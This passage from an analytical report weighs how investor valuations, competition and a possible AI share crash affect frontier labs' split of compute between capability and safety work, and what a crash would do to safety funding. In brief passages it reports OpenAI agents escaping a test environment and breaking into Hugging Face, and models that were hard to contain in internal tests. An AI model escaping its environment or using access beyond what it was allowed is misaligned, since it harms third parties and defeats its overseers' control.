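| Leader's advantage | e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
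| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

The model does not include investors, but it suggests that capital would make the race more dangerous if it helped weaker labs catch up, and safer if it went mainly to the leader. A boom could also raise e if investors believed that one lab would take nearly all the profit. A boom that doubled the value of both winning and coming second would have no effect, because the follower would be comparing the same payoffs, all doubled.

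*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reaches similarly mixed results for the price of compute. In its model, racing developers divide their spending between safety and performance. When the developers are equally matched, more expensive compute makes the race safer only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster very unlikely. Cheap capital acts much like a subsidy for compute, so its effect on safety also depends on who receives it.

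Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that safety work always slows a team down and that only one team can win. Real labs can share a market, and some safety work makes a model more useful to customers. Their race model leaves out the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for, in which labs compete on safety.

### What more safety compute might achieve

Gan studies a single lab that must divide its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field, a period that lasts 18 months at full speed. The lab puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

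The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan describes the danger as a hazard, the chance of a catastrophe each month if none has happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over a year, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same model. At full speed, half of the danger comes from the time the lab spends with dangerous models and half from steps up in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger.

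Extra safety compute has diminishing returns. Half of safety learning comes from watching the models the lab already runs, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute, so doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

The table assumes that all the extra safety compute comes from customers, who then give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the 18 months.

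| Plan | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| More safety throughout | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| More safety early, in two stages | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| More safety early, in twelve stages | 50% | over a third, falling to 5% | the rest | 51% |

None of these plans delays capability research. Early safety work is especially valuable because it reduces the danger at every later stage. It also takes less away from customers, because the lab has less compute and weaker models at the start.

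The fall from 75 to 51 percent means the total hazard drops by a little under half. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the same approach cuts it to 14 percent, the same proportional drop in the hazard. Larger sacrifices lower the risk further, to a modelled minimum of 14.5 percent if customers gave up 69 percent of their services and the lab also slowed its capability research.

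These numbers depend on chosen inputs and are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the power of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 percent. The model therefore assumes that safety research works fairly well. It also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. When Gan let the danger continue, the chance of catastrophe was 99 percent even under a plan with a fixed share for safety.

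The lab in the model has no shareholders, its rivals do not react, and its compute grows regardless of what the lab does. The model therefore can't show whether high valuations cause a lab to neglect safety, but it does show that a lab might do much more safety work without slowing down, if it can afford the revenue lost by serving fewer customers. A lab with plenty of investors' money can bear that loss more easily than one that depends on sales, so a high valuation could help safety.

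Based on Anthropic's 2026 accounts, Gan would take the extra compute from capability research instead, because customers already get less compute than they want. In the model, capability research becomes the better source once research uses more than 64 percent of compute. Anthropic's figure is at least 73 percent, but that includes compute used by free users, so its research share could be below 64 percent.

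Taking compute from research slows progress less than proportionally. If the lab halved the share of its compute used for research, the 18-month period would last about 22 months. The lab would have much more compute by the later stages, which would make up for part of the delay.

### The September call to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

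In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for AI capabilities to advance more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Elon Musk of SpaceX and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him.

Shares in AI companies fell on the next trading day. The figures below are from 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. The American figures are from premarket trading, and the European ones from the morning.

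| Company | Business | Fall on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Large investor in OpenAI | 10% |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | more than 6% |
| Infineon | Chips | more than 6% |
| Micron | Memory chips | about 5% |
| ASML | Chip-making equipment | more than 4% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | more than 2% |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet | Cloud computing | slight |

Chip shares fell 5.9 percent in a single session, according to Scott (2026) in *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call*. Investors worried that a slower industry would buy less equipment and that fewer people would adopt AI.

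If investors require a 10 percent annual return and expect a slowdown to delay all of a company's profits by eight months, its shares should lose about 6 percent. The falls were therefore consistent with investors expecting a substantial delay, or a smaller chance of a much longer one. Some investors may also have sold because the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger made strict regulation more likely.

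This reaction gives chip makers a financial reason to oppose a slowdown, but they do not decide how frontier labs divide their compute. SoftBank has more direct influence because OpenAI needs its money. Anthropic and OpenAI were not publicly traded in September, so their investors' reaction was harder to see.

Karpf doubted that Amodei should help set the pace. Anthropic was leading the race at the time and preparing to list its shares. Karpf thought a few companies competing for customers and capital with little regulation would produce very bad results, even if Amodei's concern was sincere.

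### Anthropic's delay after its listing

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. Five days later Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, those models had been hard to contain or control. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

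These fears are evidence that capabilities may have got ahead of safety, but not that high valuations caused the gap. A lab funded entirely by its customers could also build a model that it couldn't control.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted to improve its security and its alignment work, which aims to make models behave as people intend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident had led to the decision. Amodei also proposed a law that would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

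Anthropic's shares opened about 7 percent higher, Nolan reports, though they should have fallen if high valuations prevented caution. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the price had dipped below the $83 offer price the week before and rose to $98.85 in early trading.

The shares may have risen because investors thought that a safer model would bring fewer lawsuits, or that new laws would hold back Anthropic's rivals. They may also have been recovering from the previous week's fall. Even if the six-week delay pushed back all of Anthropic's profits by the same amount, the shares should lose only about 1 percent, which other news could easily hide. The rise is good evidence that investors will tolerate a short delay at one lab, but it doesn't show how they would react to a delay of a year.

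The timing can support either side. A company preparing to list has good reason to avoid bad news, and Anthropic announced the delay only after it had the money from its listing. But that money also made the delay easier to afford.

Delaying Anthropic's training run may have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone them by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and the company should have more compute by the time the run starts. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a model of how AI speeds up AI research, but even ten times that effect would be less than a month.

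Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to test the proposed waiting periods. In that model, waiting 14 days before using each new AI system for research delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and waiting 60 days delayed it by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous system, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two.

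The delay also gives people time to do safety work. If the 100 or more employees moving to safety and security stay there, their work could matter more than the extra days.

### Why labs might race without a bubble

Customers give labs a strong reason to improve their models. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue nearly covered its operating costs, and customers who find a better model can switch within weeks. Overpriced shares might let a lab build more than its customers need, but a lab with cheap shares and growing sales could still race to improve its models.

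In the race model, labs compete even without investors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, with a model in which the advantage of being first is so large that rivals deploy early however bad the shared catastrophe would be. By contrast, economists usually expect a company to wait before making a risky investment that it can't undo, especially if a mistake would be very costly.

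Rivalry between countries has a similar effect. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as Ortutay quotes him. Mills reports that President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" when he ruled out slowing AI down. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

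*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that a country in a race gives up some safety for a competitive advantage, but argues that racing is not in the country's own interest. The country may gain less than expected by winning, and racing makes its opponents more likely to race too. Governments that believe racing is in their interest will still push labs to hurry.

Rich labs can also afford more safety work. A lab with $100 billion in the bank can spend another month testing a model that a lab close to running out of money may have to release early. Anthropic's delay fits this account, but its 6 percent figure shows that a well-funded lab may still devote only a small share of its research compute to safety.

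### If share prices fell but demand did not

In most booms, share prices and customer demand rise together, so it is hard to tell which is driving capability work. When share prices fall but customers keep buying, capability work should slow if share prices were driving it and continue if demand was.

| Main influence | Capability work | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
| High valuations | Slows, mostly at labs that depend on investors | Catches up as the pressure eases |
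| Customer demand | Continues at labs whose sales cover their costs | Changes little |
| Competition between labs | Keeps its share of whatever compute labs can afford | Loses compute if a lab fears falling behind |
| Rivalry with China | Continues, perhaps with government money | Depends on what governments require |
| Rich labs' ability to pay for safety | May slow as money gets tighter | Shrinks as labs have less to spare |

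The autumn of 2026 provided a partial test of whether share prices control the pace of AI development. Chip makers' shares fell about 24 percent between June and mid-October, while estimates of Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was still 84 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. This is more consistent with customer demand and competition setting the pace than with share prices doing so.

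But a few months is a short time, and companies had ordered much of that equipment before prices fell. Anthropic could still raise a record sum in November. OpenAI, the lab that most needs investors, had to lower the valuation it was seeking, so investors did become more cautious about it.

A longer fall in share prices would allow a better comparison. If valuations drive the race, OpenAI should cut its capability research much more than Anthropic, even if both keep their customers. Researchers could check this only if both labs regularly published how they divide their compute. They would also need to know how much goes to safety research, because a lab that slowed its capability research might cut its safety research just as much.

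## What a crash in AI prices would do to capabilities and safety

People use "crash" for at least three events. AI companies' shares may fall while their revenue keeps growing. Lenders and shareholders may stop paying for new data centres, or customers may want much less AI. Any of these events can set off another, but each would affect AI progress and safety work differently.

### Three kinds of crash

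AI share prices are already falling. Nvidia's shares lost 47.5 percent between 6 October and 20 November 2026 (Bomey, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, 2026), although the company had just raised its revenue forecast. On 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell about 8 percent and CoreWeave's fell 12 percent (Associated Press, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, 2026).

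Funding for new data centres has become harder to get but has not stopped. If it did stop, the result might resemble the telecom bust, when companies laid little new fibre for most of a decade even though internet traffic kept growing.

There is no sign yet of a general fall in demand. OpenAI is behind its revenue targets, but a company can miss an ambitious target while its sales are still rising.

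If funding stopped while demand for AI kept growing, compute would become scarce and expensive. It would become cheap only if demand fell short of the capacity companies had already built. The table shows the likely first effects of each event on its own.

| | Shares fall, revenue grows | Funding for data centres stops | Demand for AI falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | Keeps growing | Grows until current projects finish | Falls as labs save money |
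| Price of renting compute | Little change | Rises | Falls |
| Labs' revenue | Keeps growing | Grows until capacity runs out | Falls |
| Donations from AI fortunes | Fall | Probably fall | Fall |

### How far progress depends on new compute

AI models improve partly because labs train them with more compute and partly because researchers find algorithms that use compute more efficiently. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. "Effective compute", which also accounts for better algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year, so algorithms must have contributed a factor of about 2.5 a year.

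If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at that rate, progress that now takes a year would take two and a half. In another of the paper's estimates, algorithms improve about sixfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take about 15 months without growth in compute, compared with about nine months with it.

Researchers might also find fewer useful algorithms if compute stopped growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements pay off mainly at large scale, so developers with the most compute gained far more from them than small ones did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows what this could mean in an extreme case. Economists usually write:

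Capability = quality of algorithms × training compute

Suppose capability is compute multiplied by algorithm quality, and compute is stuck at 10 while algorithm quality rises from 5 to 10 and then to 20. Capability should rise from 50 to 100 and then to 200. But if algorithms with a quality above 10 need more than 10 units of compute to be of any use, capability stops at 100. The paper also offers a more hopeful explanation of the evidence. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scale because they expected more compute, and they might look for different ones if they knew they wouldn't get it.

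*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes an even closer link. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The paper assumes that time horizons grow in proportion to the growth of compute, so if compute starts doubling half as often, time horizons do too. It applies this assumption to OpenAI's spending forecasts, which already implied slower compute growth, and projects that models able to do month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability would arrive seven years later than the past trend suggested.

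A funding stop would lengthen that delay. But the forecast relies on data from one company and assumes that AI can't speed up AI research without extra compute. That assumption matters more now that labs use AI for part of their research.

Labs could still afford some larger models if funding stopped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of compute at about $500 million for a current frontier training run and $1–10 billion for a next-generation run. Anthropic has raised enough to pay for several runs even at the top of that range, though it also has large compute bills. According to the report, progress would probably depend more on algorithms if companies cut their investment sharply.

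Some slowdown may come without a crash. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to build, and that investors will want to see returns from one before they fund the next.

### Whether survivors would carry on

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that a bust would stop progress. In *Bubble Politics*, an essay written after GPT-5's release in August 2025, Leicht argues that companies have mostly committed the money for the next few years of building. But these commitments are less secure than finished buildings, because many of the companies that have promised to lease equipment to labs still need to borrow to buy it.

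Another argument is that strong companies would buy what weak ones could no longer afford to keep. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* suggests that survivors might buy compute "at cents on the dollar" and even speed up their research. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expects a company such as Google to get its "pick of the wreckage", including researchers and almost-finished data-centre sites. The commenter guesses that after a bust, the largest models of 2031 would still have at least a third of the compute they would otherwise have had. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is a delay of up to about ten months.

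The economist Shane Greenstein told the publication Transformer that data centres built to train AI are poor at most other work and often far from users. Distance is the weaker objection, because, as one reader pointed out, a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about ten times as long to begin an answer. Remote sites could therefore serve customers who still wanted AI, but Greenstein's point about other uses would matter much more if demand for AI itself collapsed.

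Governments could be buyers too. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes that Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and pay for AI research that companies stop funding. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) expects AI companies to seek more military and national-security contracts and warns that China could gain ground. Military contracts might keep capability work going, but with less of it visible to the public.

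Earlier busts partly support the argument that survivors would carry on. Buyers got fibre networks cheaply, and people used them for decades. But the internet could grow for years on the spare fibre, whereas frontier labs have so far needed several times more compute every year. Buying chips in a bankruptcy sale could help one lab catch up or pull ahead, but it would not increase the industry's total compute.

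### Safety funding that depends on AI shares

Much of the money promised to charity in the AI boom is in Anthropic shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching donations were worth $156 billion at $95 a share. The other rows below apply the same calculation to other share prices.

| Anthropic share price | Value of the promised shares |
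|---|---|
| $112.71 (2 December 2026) | $185 billion |
| $95.00 | $156 billion |
| $83.00 (offer price) | $136 billion |
| $41.50 (half the offer price) | $68 billion |

Nobody has decided how much of this will go to AI safety. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so a crash before then would shrink the donations before charities received them. Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged 80 percent of their shares, but those pledges are not legally binding. Nonprofits are already preparing to grow, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Any that hire people because of these promises are taking a risk.

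Safety work currently relies on a few donors. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, expected to give about $1 billion for AI work in 2026 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. All of Coefficient Giving's other donors provided just over $200 million for all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* quotes the grant-maker as saying that much of its expected funding "depends on the valuations of some extremely volatile assets".

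This money pays for outside checks on the labs. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One of them, Redwood Research, had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that such organisations "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for checking AI just as the need for checks grew.

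After a crash, donors can maintain their grants for a while by giving away a larger share of their assets. If a foundation gives away 10 percent of its assets each year and the assets halve, it can keep its grants the same by giving away 20 percent.

AI safety work has suddenly lost funding before. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund, which had been paying for such work, closed. FTX had defrauded its customers of the money, so that loss was more abrupt than a fall in Anthropic's shares would be.

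### Safety cuts, early releases and extra time

Labs that run short of money might cut work that brings in no revenue, such as safety work. OpenAI relies on investors for about half of its costs, so without them it would have to cut its spending by about half. Cutting safety work could not save nearly that much. If safety's share of research compute at OpenAI is close to Anthropic's 6 percent, most of the savings would have to come from capability work and services to customers.

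After a crash, OpenAI might still cut both capabilities and safety research by half, or shorten its testing so that a new model started earning sooner. No earlier bust shows how a frontier lab would behave, so both possibilities are conjecture. Labs have also cut safety work without a crash, as OpenAI did when it dissolved a safety team in 2024.

A crash could also help safety organisations hire. Transformer notes that the internet bust left many skilled developers looking for work at lower salaries. Berger says that government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and they could compete better if labs paid less. The institutes would still need their own budgets.

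Slower progress would give safety researchers more time. Suppose 1,000 researchers have two years before AI becomes dangerous, so they can do 2,000 person-years of work. If a crash in share prices halves their number but delays the danger to four years, they can still do 2,000. If it halves their number and AI keeps improving as fast as before, they can do only 1,000.

Some donors own AI shares so that they will have more to give if AI advances quickly. This works if a fall in the shares means that the danger from AI is further away, but not if they fall for other reasons, as Nvidia's partly did because of a scandal.

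### What a bust would do to AI policy

Leicht thinks a bust would do more damage to AI policy than to AI. Many AI investments can't all succeed together. If frontier labs keep most of the profit from AI, for example, companies that sell products built on their models will earn little. As some of these bets fail, politicians may conclude that AI as a whole was overhyped and give it less support, which would worry investors and cause more selling.

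Leicht expects a crash in AI prices to discredit the experts who won influence by predicting fast progress. Government help for AI companies, such as quicker permits for data centres, would become harder to defend. Laws against catastrophic risks would also become harder to defend, because they depend on people believing that AI will become very powerful. Populist campaigns against AI would gain support.

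*We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a 2025 forum post, argues that a crash would be an opportunity to campaign for restrictions on AI. Labs short of money would find it harder to resist them, and people would be angry about the waste and harm. The author would rather campaign while the industry is weak than wait for AI to cause a disaster, since by then the models might be too capable to control easily. But the author thinks that AI safety groups are too insular to lead such a campaign, and that warnings about powerful AI would sound ridiculous after a crash. The post therefore suggests funding a counter-movement outside the AI safety community.

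A commenter replied that healthy companies would buy the failed labs, that people would keep using AI, and that only investors would be outraged. The author answered that creative workers and families targeted by deepfakes were already angry. Later events support the author on this point. Bomey reports that voters overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on data centres in the November 2026 elections. This was after years of boom and only a month of falling share prices, so public anger does not seem to depend on a crash.

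A bust can lead to regulation, as the crash of 1929 did. The historian Margaret O'Mara told Transformer that the rules President Franklin Roosevelt introduced after that crash may have helped America to grow later. Those rules mostly dealt with banks and the sale of shares, however. *After the AI Crash* similarly proposes to prosecute fraud, support workers and limit risky finance, none of which would stop a lab from building a dangerous model. Earlier busts therefore support the prediction that Congress would regulate, but it is conjecture that the new rules would address the dangers that safety researchers worry about most.

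People could also decide that AI had never been dangerous. Armstrong thinks that after a bust the public would see talk of AI risk as a sales trick, or as something repeated by people who had fallen for one. Funders and journalists would turn to other topics, and fewer talented young people would enter the field.

Armstrong wrote in late 2025 about a bust in which large language models turn out to be a dead end. Alignment researchers would then have more time, and he suggests several ways to use it. They could show that present-day harms, such as chatbots that manipulate people, are small versions of the problem they study. They could work with AI ethics researchers, whom they have often ignored, and criticise companies that exaggerated the danger to attract investors. To judge the next technology better, they would also need to explain why language models had fallen short.

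This is sensible advice for that case, but a bust would not show that it applied. Armstrong says that AI could transform the economy even if its makers fail to profit from it. Yet he treats a bubble as evidence that language models do not lead to human-level AI. His evidence that they were improving only slowly is also out of date, because they became much more capable in 2026.

The critics give conflicting advice. Leicht tells people who made bold predictions to keep quiet after a bust, because defending themselves would only remind politicians of the predictions. Armstrong wants safety researchers to speak up, but about harms people can already see. The forum post favors funding campaigners from outside the field instead.

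### A warning from 2024

In May 2024 Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned that AI shares could crash and that people working on AI safety should prepare. Using option prices, he estimated about a 15 percent chance that Nvidia's shares would lose half their value within a year. He suggested that AI shares might crash if AI revenue merely failed to double in a year. If they halved, he might add a couple of years to his estimate of when AI would transform the world. He also expected that after a crash donors would have less to give and the public would see safety advocates as alarmists.

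Nvidia did lose almost half its value, but more than two years after Todd's warning and from a much higher price. Its shares cost about $90 when Todd wrote, adjusted for a later split, and $139.08 on the afternoon of 4 December 2026 (Ivanov, 2026, *Nasdaq 100 falls 2.2% as Nvidia drops 7.6% on AI profit doubts*). Anyone who sold on reading the warning would have missed a gain of about 50 percent, even after the crash.

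The trigger Todd suggested did not occur. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's grew even faster. But he also thought AI software would need to earn hundreds of billions of dollars within a couple of years to justify what companies were then spending on chips. In the third quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualized revenue of about $108 billion. Other companies sell AI software too, but investors have much the same doubts he described about whether revenue will catch up with spending.

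His predictions about the aftermath have not come true so far. AI has kept improving, and warnings about its dangers grew louder during the autumn as share prices fell. It is too early to see any effect on donations or on the compute that companies will install in 2028.

Todd has since added that past investment had already "baked in" a couple of years of compute growth, and that share prices could crash without investment falling much. But he thought this was more plausible in 2024, when the large cloud companies could pay for their chips out of steady profits. They now spend far more relative to their revenue and borrow more of the money, so a fall in share prices is more likely to cut off funding.
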